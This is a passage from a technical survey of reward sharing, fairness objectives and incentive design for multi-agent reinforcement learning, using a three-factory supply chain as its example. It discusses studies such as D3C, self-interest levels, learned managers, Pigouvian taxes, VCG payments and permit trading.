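Sharing the reward cannot solve a problem created by the all-or-nothing target in the actual experiment. If 140 parts must move, "nobody moves" remains an equilibrium under the chain-wide bonus, the difference reward and any degree of mixing, because a factory that moves parts when no others do gains nothing, even for the group. The penalty for late orders avoids this problem because every order counts. For the factories, replacing the threshold with a reward that rises steadily with each part moved may matter more than how widely they share the reward.

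### How much mixing is enough?

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward sharing cooperation requires. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward, and the rest is split equally among the others. The *self-interest level* $s^*$ is the largest share that every agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough.

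For the factories with a steadily rising reward, moving a part changes the mixed reward by

$$s(b - c) + (1-s)\,b = b - sc ,$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving a part and $b$ is the benefit to each factory. Cooperation therefore pays when $s$ is below $b/c$, or about 0.42. Each factory could keep 42 per cent of its reward and would have to give 29 per cent to each of the others. The level can never fall below $1/n$ in a social dilemma, because an agent that keeps $1/n$ gives everyone's reward equal weight and so has a team reward.

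Some games have more than one limit on $s$. In an example by Willis and colleagues, players contribute to a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by $k_1$ and the rest by a smaller factor $k_2$, then divides the proceeds equally among the $n$ players. Players contribute the first part when $s$ is below $k_1/n$ and the rest only when $s$ is below $k_2/n$. With ten players and factors of 5 and 2, the limits are 0.5 and 0.2.

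In Markov games the level has to be estimated by experiment. Willis and colleagues first trained PPO agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time so the agents could learn the game before facing a full group. They then reduced $s$ in steps and continued training. Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding, since agents that learn to cooperate from there would probably do so from other starting points. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best total observed.

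In Commons Harvest, where seven agents must avoid stripping patches of apples bare, the level was between 29 and 33 per cent. Total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33 per cent of its own reward and 540 when it kept 29 per cent. An agent that keeps 29 per cent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the level was between 25 and 29 per cent, but the boundary was less clear because total reward rose only from 4,173 at 29 per cent to 4,613 at 25 per cent. Both estimates come from five training runs.

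In both games, agents trained at the self-interest level did better than agents with a full team reward ($s = 0.14$). This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that partly shared rewards beat a common reward in Clean Up. The starting point also mattered, since agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than $s^*$, though more slowly.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma under the paper's definition. Some of its mushrooms reward the whole group, and eating one makes more of the same kind grow, so even selfish agents gain from eating them in the long run. PPO agents learned this only when the experimenters added players gradually. The gap Guo and colleagues found between training on own rewards and training on common rewards in a similar mushroom game may therefore come partly from poor learning.

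The definition requires total reward to rise whenever one more agent cooperates, so it also excludes the factories' threshold game. In that game, a factory that moves 50 parts alone when 140 are needed lowers the total reward.

### Letting the agents adjust the mix

A designer who does not know the right mix can let the agents search for it. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets each agent control how it distributes its loss, the negative of its reward, among the group. The proportions are never negative and add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same and nobody has to supply extra reward. At first, each agent keeps 99 per cent of its own loss.

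The agents adjust these proportions to lower the price of anarchy. Computing that ratio exactly would require knowing both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound that covers only the small range of behaviour the agents pass through in one learning step. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its proportions while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. In reinforcement learning, each agent tries a random change for a while and, if its results get worse, shifts its proportions in the opposite direction.

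D3C was tested on a small road network with four drivers. When a shortcut is closed, the drivers split between two routes and each trip takes 65 minutes. When it opens, every driver has a reason to use it, and each trip takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners settled at 80 minutes, a price of anarchy of about 1.23, while drivers using D3C stayed close to the best possible times.

The rule is less effective when agents are stuck in a stable bad outcome, as factories that have settled on the cheap supplier would be. If losses are no longer changing, the proportions stay fixed unless the designer adds a small constant to keep them moving. The bound also doesn't cover equilibria far from where the agents currently are. Finally, the rule requires every agent to broadcast its reward to the others.

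### Lazy agents and permanent cleaners

Sharing rewards makes *credit assignment*, working out which action earned which reward, harder. A factory that learns from the chain's total reward has to pick out the effect of its own orders from the demand swings of all three factories. If these swings are independent and equally large, the total has three times the variance of one factory's own reward, so detecting a gain of a given size takes about three times as many weeks. A difference reward removes much of this noise because it subtracts what the others would have earned anyway.

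Agents may also stop pursuing their own part of the task. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with *social value orientation*, a concept from social psychology that describes how a person wants rewards to be divided. They express the division between agent $i$ and the others as an angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

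where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{SVO}$ and learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{SVO} - \theta\bigr| ,$$

where $w$ sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° aims at equal rewards, and 90° is purely altruistic. A free-riding factory that earns 1.17 while the other two earn 0.92 is at 38°, so with a target of 45° it would lose some reward for being ahead.

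McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Clean Up or a harvesting game. The agents in a population either all had the same target (uniform) or had targets that varied around an average (mixed). The equality score ranges from 0, when one agent earned everything, to 1, when all agents earned the same.

| Population | Clean Up: total / equality | Harvesting: total / equality |
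|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −10 / 0.16 | 588 / 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1 / 0.54 | 666 / 0.97 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 / 0.38 | 764 / 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 / 0.87 | 1,168 / 0.76 |
| Uniform, 90° | 564 / 0.41 | 1,553 / 0.29 |

Uniform altruists earned a lot in the harvesting game, but a few agents collected most of the reward. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents still have to eat them. Most agents specialised in helping, whoever else was in the group.

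McKee and colleagues credit diversity with preventing this, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed one may have succeeded in Clean Up only because 75° is a better target than 90°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, diversity made little difference. Agents that aimed for equal rewards earned almost nothing in Clean Up whether the population was uniform or mixed, perhaps because their rewards are already equal when they all earn nothing.

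Gemp and colleagues saw a similar division of labour among five agents in Clean Up. Under a fully shared reward, two agents always cleaned and earned nothing while three ate apples. With D3C, the agents took turns. A company that owned all the factories might not care that one of them always buys the fast parts, but separate firms would find such an arrangement hard to accept.

### A supply chain where sharing lowered the total

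The closest test to the factories' problem is a simulation in *Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026), in which a factory supplies a single retailer. The two learn separately, and each decides every day how much to order. The retailer buys and sells at the same price, 6 per item, so it usually runs at a loss. It pays 140 for each item it is short, while the factory pays 70.

Under the "collaborative" reward, each agent is also penalised for the other's shortages. The factory loses 20 for each item the retailer is short, and the retailer loses 10 for each item it orders beyond the factory's stock. Wang and colleagues chose this penalty because they consider profit sharing between firms unrealistic and because a shortage anywhere in the chain can damage everyone's reputation.

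They also varied what the factory tells the retailer about its stock: nothing, the true figure, or a random number, which they call lying. In a fourth version, the factory chooses among these options each day. They trained the agents for 60,000 simulated days and repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the combined reward of both agents, adjusted so the extra penalties do not distort the comparison.

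| Demand and reward | No figure | True figure | Random figure | Factory chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, own rewards | 1,323 | 1,317 | 1,335 | 1,311 |
| High, collaborative | 1,262 | 1,195 | 1,312 | 1,288 |
| Low, own rewards | −52 | −119 | −145 | −128 |
| Low, collaborative | 8 | 22 | −145 | −55 |

High demand averaged 10 items a day and low demand 2. Under high demand, the collaborative reward lowered the total in all four versions, by 2 to 9 per cent. A likely reason is that the agents had little or no influence over the extra penalties, which added noise to their rewards without improving their decisions. The trained factories never ran out of stock, so the retailer had no factory shortages to prevent. The factory could do little about the retailer's shortages either, because in the published equations the retailer receives its full order whatever the factory has in stock.

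Under low demand, factories sometimes ran out of stock, and the retailer could help by ordering less. Here the collaborative reward raised the total in three of the four versions. The best total, 22, came from combining this reward with true stock figures, which had lowered the total when each agent maximised only its own reward.

The experimenters fixed the "lying" factory's policy of reporting random numbers, so it did not learn to deceive anyone. Under high demand, when each agent received its own reward, this policy raised the total by only 12 points, or 0.9 per cent, compared with sharing nothing. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The advantage was larger with the collaborative reward, at 50 points, but a factory that could choose its messages did not discover this advantage. It sent random figures 36 per cent of the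 time and earned less than a factory that always sent them.

The low-demand results also show that sharing stock figures can help the chain at one member's expense. With the collaborative reward, sharing true figures raised the factory's result from 5 to 110 but lowered the retailer's from 3 to −88.

### Fairness objectives

Several newer methods try to prevent such one-sided outcomes by changing how agents combine their rewards. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace the sum of rewards with the sum of their logarithms, which is largest when the product of the rewards is largest. Rewards of 4, 1 and 1 have a higher sum than three rewards of 1.8, but a lower product (4 compared with 5.8), so the method prefers the equal division. Agent $i$ maximises

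$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j ,$$

where $V_i$ is its expected long-run reward and $\alpha$ is its degree of altruism. In training, the logarithm gives more weight to improvements for agents that have little.

For two-player dilemmas, Xu and colleagues calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If the temptation to defect $T$ is greater than the reward for cooperation $R$, the condition is

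$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S},$$

where $S$ is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. With the factories' idealised rewards of 1.17, 0.92 and 0.42, treated as a two-player game, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.31. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium at that level, so learners that start out defecting may never change.

In their version of Clean Up with seven agents, agents with the fair objective harvested about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the sum. Only two of the agents maximising the sum learned to harvest. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of fairness, because training lasted only 300,000 steps and the agents with the summed reward may not have finished learning. Willis and colleagues trained for 18 million steps at each stage. Among the fair agents, partial altruism ($\alpha = 0.7$) again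 beat full altruism. The logarithm requires positive rewards, which is inconvenient for firms that sometimes make a loss.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, change the learning step rather than the rewards. Each agent calculates which change to its policy would most improve its own reward and which would most improve the group's average reward. If the two changes conflict, the agent starts with the one that improves whichever reward is lower and removes the part that would lower the other reward.

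Suppose a factory's own reward is lower than the group's average. Its own reward would improve fastest if it cut its fast orders by 1 and raised its stock by 1, while the group's average would improve fastest if the factory raised its fast orders by 2 and its stock by 1. Removing the part of the first change that conflicts with the second leaves a cut of 0.6 in fast orders and a rise of 1.2 in stock. A small step in this direction helps the factory without harming the group.

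In Clean Up with four agents, agents trained with the method earned about as much as agents trained on the group's average reward, and divided it more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Kim and Sycara prove that an agent's own reward and the group's average converge, but only if conflicts between them keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen.

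An earlier method builds altruism and fairness into a single formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use

$$u_i = \Bigl(\sum_j w^i_j R_j^{\rho}\Bigr)^{1/\rho}$$

for positive long-run rewards $R_j$. The weights $w^i_j$ determine how much agent $i$ cares about each agent, and $\rho$ how much it dislikes inequality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is ordinary reward mixing, and as $\rho$ falls, the agents with the lowest rewards count for more. Wei and colleagues report higher and more equal rewards than with selfish agents or agents that are only averse to inequality.

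### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

Nearly all these methods assume that an agent knows what the others earn. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that this information is available in simulations but rarely outside them. Competing manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their vehicles' objectives with one another.

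Their alternative is for each agent to judge the others' situation by its own standards. It learns a model of its own reward from experience, then applies the model to what it sees the others do. A factory that watches a rival ship 80 items, order 90 cheap and 10 expensive parts and hold 20 items in stock could estimate the rival's profit score as

$$\frac{800 - 180 - 50 - 20 - 400}{300} = 0.5 .$$

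The agent can then use such estimates in place of the true rewards, for example in a mixed reward or a penalty for inequality.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in three social dilemmas, and the best version earned more than ordinary PPO in all three. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave, it matched agents that knew the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents that knew the true rewards earned a higher total, but almost all of the extra reward went to one agent.

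The method works best when all agents have the same reward function, as they did in the main experiments. If the rival factory paid 7 for a fast part instead of 5, its true score would be 0.43. During training, the agents also need to see one another's observations and actions. A factory would need to see its rivals' orders and stock, which firms may be as reluctant to reveal as their profits.

### Who would adopt such a reward?

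A company that owns all three factories can choose their rewards and judge the result by total profit and punctuality. Its main difficulty is finding a reward that gives weight to the other factories without making learning too hard. The experiments in Clean Up suggest starting with partial reward sharing instead of a full team reward.

Independent firms face the same dilemma when they choose their agents' rewards. Suppose one firm adopts a mixed reward and its agent learns to move 100 parts a week, while the other two firms' agents move none. With the steadily rising reward, the firm pays 0.50 and gets back 0.21, so it loses 0.29 a week by its own accounts. Each of the others gains 0.21 without changing anything. All three would be better off if they all adopted mixed rewards, but each would prefer to leave this to the others.

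Willis and colleagues therefore present reward exchange as a contract in which agents commit in advance to hand over part of their rewards. They suggest that fishing nations could share profits this way to protect fish stocks. The factories would have to give away at least 58 per cent of their rewards, a large share for firms that may later become competitors.

Such schemes also face a general limit. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, by which no mechanism can always be efficient, balance its budget, attract voluntary participants and give them no reason to deviate. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget. For independent factories to adopt a shared reward, it would have to be made profitable for them, either through an agreement that binds all three or through payments from outside.

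## Can an outside manager pay the agents to meet the target?

A manager can do this in simulation. When Akatsuka and colleagues added a manager, an extra agent that pays the factories for their orders, the factories' average reward rose from 0.505 to 0.625. The payments were much too small to cover the cost of the fast parts, so they probably worked by helping the factories coordinate. If each factory does better by buying cheap parts whatever the others do, the manager has to keep paying, and a charge or limit on cheap parts may work better.

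### How the manager works

The manager is a fourth learning agent that places no orders of its own. Every week follows the same steps:

1. The manager observes 531 numbers, namely everything the three factories observe and the orders they placed the week before.
2. It shows each factory a signal consisting of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for each supplier.
3. Each factory takes the signal into account with its other observations and places its orders.
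4. A week later, the manager multiplies each order by the matching number and pays the factory the total.

The payment to factory $i$ in week $t$ is therefore

$$\hat r^i_t = \hat s^{i,0}_{t-1}\,a^{i,0}_{t-1} + \hat s^{i,1}_{t-1}\,a^{i,1}_{t-1},$$

where $\hat s^{i,0}$ and $\hat s^{i,1}$ are the signals for the cheap and the expensive supplier, and $a^{i,0}$ and $a^{i,1}$ are the factory's orders. In effect, the signal announces a subsidy per part before the factory orders. The manager can offer each factory a different subsidy, but it can't charge anyone, and it can't make a subsidy depend on whether the chain meets its target.

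Each factory maximises its own reward plus the payments it receives. The manager maximises

$$J^M = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \left(r^i_t - \hat r^i_t\right),$$

the factories' own rewards minus the payments. It counts a payment as a loss even though a factory receives the money, so a subsidy is worthwhile only if it raises the factories' own rewards by more than it costs.

Akatsuka and colleagues trained the manager and the factories together from scratch, with the same algorithm and number of runs as before. The factories' rewards fell early in training because the manager started with random subsidies and then quickly cut them.

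### What the manager achieved

| Average per factory and week | No manager | With manager |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's reward without payments | 0.505 | 0.617 |
| Factory's reward with payments | 0.505 | 0.625 |
| Manager's reward | 0.505 | 0.610 |

The paper gives the manager's improvement as 20.1 per cent, but the figures in its table give 20.8 per cent. The results also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.025 to 0.079. If these standard deviations are across the ten runs, the gain of 0.112 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

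The factories bought more from the expensive supplier. Their profit score fell, but the punctuality bonuses they earned more than made up for it. The manager increased the weighted sum of profit and punctuality. The paper concludes that the manager increases the total profit of all the players, but its plots contradict this.

### Why were such small payments enough?

By the end of training, each factory received an average of 0.008 a week (0.625 minus 0.617). Moving one part to the expensive supplier costs a factory 0.005, so the payment covered the extra cost of fewer than two parts. In the simplified week with one day of cheap production, each factory would have to move about 47 parts.

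Larger payments early in training may have led the factories to a better equilibrium, where they stayed after the manager cut the payments. The earlier stag hunt shows how this could work. A factory that moves 50 parts alone loses 0.25, so a payment slightly above that makes moving worthwhile. Once all three move, each would lose 0.25 by stopping, even without a payment. So the manager only has to pay until each factory has learned to expect the others to move.

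The signal may also have helped by giving the factories information. The manager sees all three factories' stocks and forecasts, while a factory sees only its own stock. If the signal varies with the state of the whole chain, a factory could learn from it when its fast parts are likely to matter, even if the subsidy is tiny.

The manager may instead have helped mainly by making up for poor exploration. Random subsidies for both suppliers gave the factories a reason to order more from each, so the factories may have come across the bonus more often than they would have on their own.

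These explanations are inferences. Akatsuka and colleagues did not test a signal without payments, or payments that the factories could not see in advance. They also did not switch the manager off after training, which would have shown whether the factories keep cooperating without it.

Temporary payments would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Under the reward that rises steadily with punctuality, a factory loses about 0.0029 on each part it moves, however many the others move, so it stops moving parts as soon as the subsidy falls below that amount. This manager would not start paying, because the three factories together gain only about 0.0013 from each part moved, less than half of the subsidy needed.

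A manager that could make payments depend on the outcome would have a cheaper option under the all-or-nothing bonus. In the stag hunt, it could promise to pay each factory that moves 50 parts slightly more than 0.25 if the chain misses its target. Moving would then be the better choice whatever the others did, so all three would move, the chain would meet its target, and the manager would pay nothing. This promise goes further than the refunds in Cadsby and Maynes's experiments.

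### A leader and its followers

Economists and engineers describe such problems as a game between a leader, who sets the incentives, and followers, who respond to them. *Incentive design* means choosing payments $x$ that solve

$$\max_{x,\,\pi}\; V_L(\pi) - w\,C(x) \quad \text{such that each } \pi_i \text{ is a best response to } x .$$

Here $V_L$ is the value to the leader of the followers' policies $\pi$, $C(x)$ is the cost of the payments, and $w$ is the weight the leader gives to that cost. The problem has two levels because the leader has to solve the followers' problems to find out what a payment will achieve. As a shortcut, Akatsuka and colleagues' manager learns from followers that are still learning.

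In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) combine the two levels into a single problem. Their method adjusts the payments and the followers' policies together, while requiring each follower to do as well as it can under those payments. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the result, though this point may not be the best one.

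A small example from the paper shows why. The leader wants two followers to give up their own goals. It earns 5 if one of them does and 6 if both do. The first follower changes its behaviour for a payment of 1, and the second for 2.

| Payments to first / second follower | Leader's result after payments |
|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 4 |
| 0 / 2 | 3 |
| 1 / 2 | 3 |

Paying only the first follower is best, but all four rows are stationary points. A leader that starts at zero and offers 0.1 loses 0.1 and changes nothing, so it goes back to zero. A manager that tries small subsidies for fast parts could get stuck in the same way.

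In the experiments, a leader paid two robots on a grid to go to a less attractive destination, and the outcome also depended on the policies the robots started with. With the same initial payments, the leader's final result was 8.94 when the robots started with policies that were good for the leader, but only 0.07 when they started with policies that were best for themselves.

This theory does not yet cover the factories, because Wei and colleagues assume that one follower's actions never affect another's situation. Factories that share a supplier violate this assumption.

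### Designing payments through predicted equilibria

When followers do affect one another, the leader has to predict an equilibrium instead of separate best responses. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, use two neural networks for this. One proposes payments for a given game, and the other, trained beforehand, predicts the resulting equilibrium. The second network also shows how the equilibrium would shift if the payments changed slightly, which helps train the first.

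A game can have many equilibria, so Thoma and colleagues use only the most random one in a chosen class. They tried both coarse correlated equilibria and the narrower class of *correlated equilibria*, in which no agent gains by deviating even after seeing its recommended action.

In one of Thoma and colleagues' tasks, a principal pays two agents according to the outcome because it can't see what each did. They compare this to a father who finds a Christmas tree standing but doesn't know which of his children helped. A retailer that sees late deliveries but not the factories' orders is in a similar position. In another task, two players each choose a machine for a job, and the designer taxes their choices to make the busiest machine finish sooner. Factories crowding onto one supplier pose a similar problem.

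| Task and type of equilibrium | Improvement with predicted equilibria | Improvement with an exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Machines, correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Machines, coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The improvements shrink considerably when an exact solver replaces the predicted equilibria. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the payment network exploits errors in the prediction network. With exact correlated equilibria, the taxes made matters worse in 43 per cent of the machine games. A designer should therefore check learned payments against an independent calculation of how the agents will respond. The tests covered only two-player, one-shot games without stock or back orders.

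*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem for very large groups by treating many interchangeable agents as an infinite population, in which no single agent affects the total. The paper proves that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents make the error ten times smaller. This approximation could help a city set a road toll, but it is much less reliable for three factories, because each one can determine whether the chain meets its target.

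### Paying an agent whose preferences are unknown

*Principal-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed by Ivanov and colleagues in 2024, applies the economics of contracts to Markov decision processes. A principal offers payments for actions or outcomes, and an agent takes those payments into account when choosing its actions. According to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the algorithm from Ivanov and colleagues alternates between improving the agent's policy and improving the principal's. It converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side gains by deviating at any point in the game. Helou also reports that extensions to several agents reduced social dilemmas in games such as Coins.

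Helou's own method is for a principal that doesn't know the agent's preferences. It first estimates the smallest payment that makes the agent choose action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\tau^*_s(a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ and then acts in its own best interest. The principal finds this payment by repeated halving. If the agent accepts 0.50 but refuses 0.25, the principal next tries 0.375. Each offer has to stand for many episodes, because a learning agent needs time to respond.

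The principal then chooses the actions that maximise its own reward minus these payments, which also maximises the combined reward of both sides. Over an episode, the payments equal what the agent gives up by not following its own best policy, so the principal bears the agent's losses as well as its own. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best combined reward tends to zero if the agent has low regret and the principal can observe every state often enough.

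A small simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test the full method. An agent travelling to a goal can go fast, which pollutes, or take a detour that reduces pollution but lowers its own reward. A fixed subsidy for the detour made the agent take it more often, which lowered pollution and raised the combined reward.

The method assumes a single agent. With several factories, the smallest payment that works for one factory depends on what the others do. In the stag hunt, that payment is 0.25 when the other two stay and zero when they both move, so a principal that measured it early in training would pay far too much later.

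### A charge on cheap parts

A manager can also put a tax on cheap parts equal to the harm that each purchase does to others. This is called a *Pigouvian tax*, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

This example uses the simplified week with one day of cheap production and the reward that rises steadily until 240 items are on time. One unit of money is worth 0.5/300 in reward. Moving a part away from the overloaded cheap supplier costs a factory 3 and gives each of the three factories a benefit worth 1.25. A factory that leaves the part there therefore costs the other two 2.50 in total.

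Suppose the manager charges 2.50 for each cheap part. Moving a part then costs a factory only 0.50 and earns it 1.25, so the factories move parts until the chain reaches its target. They stop there, at 140, because moving another part would still cost 0.50 but earn no more bonus. Any charge between 1.75 and 3 has the same effect, so the manager doesn't need to know the harm exactly.

The remaining 160 cheap parts bring in 400 a week. What happens to this money determines whether the factories benefit:

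| Policy | Average reward per factory |
|---|---|
| No charge, all parts cheap | 0.88 |
| Charge of 2.50, manager keeps the money | 0.71 |
| Charge of 2.50, manager returns the money | 0.93 |

If the manager returns the charges in equal thirds, each factory recovers a third of what it paid. The effective charge then falls to 1.67, which is just too low to make moving worthwhile. The manager can avoid this by dividing each factory's charges between the other two.

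The charge is less useful with the all-or-nothing bonus. At any charge below 3, if only one factory moves parts, it still pays extra and gets no bonus, so it remains an equilibrium for no factory to move any. Above 3, the factories move all 300 parts, although only 140 are needed.

### Charging each factory for the harm it causes

A planner can avoid this coordination problem by choosing the orders itself. It then needs honest information from the factories about their costs. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism for such cases. Agents report how much they value each possible plan, and the mechanism picks the plan $f$ with the highest total value. Agent $i$ then pays

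$$p_i = W_{-i}(g) - W_{-i}(f),$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the total value of a plan to all agents except $i$, and $g$ is the plan for which that total is highest. The payment is the difference between how well the others could have done without agent $i$ and how well they do under the chosen plan.

Without factory A, the other two factories would need to move 60 parts to ship 80 per cent of their 200 orders on time. With A, the chain has to move 140. If the plan has A move 80 parts, the others are no worse off and A pays nothing. If A moves 47, the others have to move 33 more than they would without A, and A pays about 100 to cover the expense. If A moves none, it pays 240. A's total cost is the same in each case, so it has no reason to lie about its costs to get a different share.

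Each agent does best by reporting honestly because the payment leaves it with the group's total value minus an amount it can't influence. The difference reward in the previous section has the same structure, but it only changes a training signal, whereas this scheme requires the firms to pay real money.

### Permits for cheap parts

A manager that doesn't know the right price can instead limit the quantity. Under *cap and trade*, it issues a fixed number of permits, which the agents can buy and sell. If the factories need a permit for each cheap part and only 160 are available, they have to get the other 140 parts from the fast, expensive supplier. The factories can then meet the target without relying on one another to cooperate. Buying these parts is still better than losing sales, because each part costs 5 and the finished item sells for 10.

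Permits also cope well with uncertain demand. If total demand is $D$ and the factories buy exactly enough parts, the chain meets its target as long as the number of cheap parts is at most

$$100 + 0.2\,D .$$

This limit varies only from 130 to 190 across the range of demand, although the number of parts that must move varies from 20 to 260. The manager could therefore issue 130 permits every week. In an average week, the factories would then buy 30 more fast parts than necessary, at an extra cost of 90 on sales of 3,000. The real factories order based on a forecast, so they would still sometimes miss the target.

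Ng and colleagues simulate cap and trade with two oil refineries, one of which emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output. With no price on emissions, the refineries emit 302,664 tons a day. A fixed price of $190 a ton reduces this to about 28,700. A third policy caps emissions at 15,000 tons and sells the permits in five batches. The higher bidder wins each batch and pays the amount the other bid.

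If both refineries always bid the full value of a batch, they pay $11.2 million for the permits, or about $750 per permit. Refineries that learned to bid by Q-learning, each rewarded for its own profit, brought the average price down to about $100. When Ng and colleagues rewarded them for their joint profit, the price fell to zero. When each refinery also gained from the other's losses, the price stayed around $550.

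The refineries never communicated. Low bids can be profitable partly because a refinery that already has permits values the next batch much less. In the version with full-value bids, the cleaner refinery pays $6.1 million for the first batch. Had it let its rival win that batch, it could have bought the second for $2.4 million.

Permits keep emissions within the cap whatever the price, so learning agents can push the price down without weakening the limit. In this respect permits are more robust than charges. But a manager that relies on the revenue, or uses the price to judge how scarce capacity is, could be badly misled.

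### Penalties for late delivery

Supply contracts often penalise late delivery. If each factory is penalised for its own late orders, it still ignores the delays it causes the others, as described in the previous section. A penalty on the cheap supplier avoids this, because the supplier is responsible for every order in the queue.

Suppose the supplier sells parts for 2 and must pay 3 for each part that arrives late. It then loses 1 on each of these, even before production costs, so it does best to accept only the 100 orders it can finish in time. The other 200 go to the expensive supplier, and the chain ships everything on time. The extra cost is 600, compared with 420 for just reaching the target. If the supplier could also raise its price, it would keep some of the benefit of its scarce capacity.

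A penalty below 2 would not deter the supplier from accepting too many orders at the fixed price. The supplier would still earn something on each late part, while the factories and their retailers bore the rest of the cost.

### Who pays for the manager?

Akatsuka and colleagues have in mind an independent organisation that benefits from the factories' profits and can return some of them as incentives. In their results, however, profit fell when the manager was present, so such an organisation would earn less by taking on that role. The retailers are more plausible funders, since they benefit from punctual deliveries.

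The final payments would be easy to afford, at about 14 a week for the whole chain, or less than half a per cent of sales. But this figure covers only the last 25 episodes and excludes the larger subsidies early in training. A funder could avoid those by training the manager in a simulation, provided real factories respond as the simulated ones do.

Another solution is to make the payments sum to zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding fixed amounts to charges and subsidies that depend on the agents' actions. A planner that knows the agents' preferences can then make the best joint outcome the only equilibrium without outside money. If the planner has to learn the preferences, the average imbalance still tends to zero, but someone has to cover the deficits in the meantime.

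Some agents may not want to take part even if the payments balance. A factory with unusually high costs for fast parts might pay more in charges than it gains from punctuality, and it would refuse to join unless the others compensated it.

### What the manager must know

The manager in the experiment sees all the factories' stocks and orders, and it learns from their rewards. A parent company would have this information about its own factories, but competing firms would be reluctant to share it. VCG charges require even more information, since the planner has to estimate, for each agent, how the others would have fared without it. Ng and colleagues describe a method that learns these estimates from experience, but it still needs every agent to report its rewards.

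Zhang and colleagues show that a planner can infer agents' preferences from their behaviour. The planner announces payments at the start of each season, observes an imperfect record of what the agents do, and updates its estimates. It varies the payments slightly at random to see how the agents react, and reduces these variations as it learns. In the long run, its average loss compared with a fully informed planner tends to zero.

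The guarantee can be very slow. With the best rate of experimentation, the bound on the average loss after $H$ seasons shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$H^{-1/(2n+1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of variables that describe the shared state. Halving the bound takes eight times as many seasons with one variable and about two million times as many with ten. Actual learning may be faster, but a planner for a supply chain with dozens of variables could not rely on this result.

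The theory also assumes that the planner knows how the system responds to the agents' actions, that costs are quadratic, and that the agents play the unique equilibrium every season. The last two assumptions fail for the factories, because their bonus jumps at the target and their game has many equilibria.

### Agents that exploit the manager

Akatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that their factories are simple learners. More sophisticated agents might exploit the manager, and stubborn ones might ignore its incentives.

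A factory could exploit the payment scheme by cooperating only while it receives a subsidy. In the stag hunt, once the other two factories move 50 parts each, the third factory's cooperation adds 1.25 a week to the group's total reward. A manager that learns from experience would see the target missed whenever it stopped paying that factory, and would conclude that a payment of, say, 0.40 is worthwhile, even though the factory would gain 0.25 by cooperating unpaid. If the other two copied this tactic, the manager would face demands of 1.20 a week. That is more than the 0.75 gained when all three cooperate rather than none, so the scheme could collapse.

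Methods that estimate the smallest acceptable payment have the same weakness, since an agent can refuse low offers to make itself look expensive. Helou rules this out by assuming the agent has low regret, because an agent that keeps refusing profitable offers would accumulate regret. Helou also cites earlier work on simpler problems showing that some such assumption is necessary. Without any restriction on how agents respond, the principal's total loss can grow in proportion to time.

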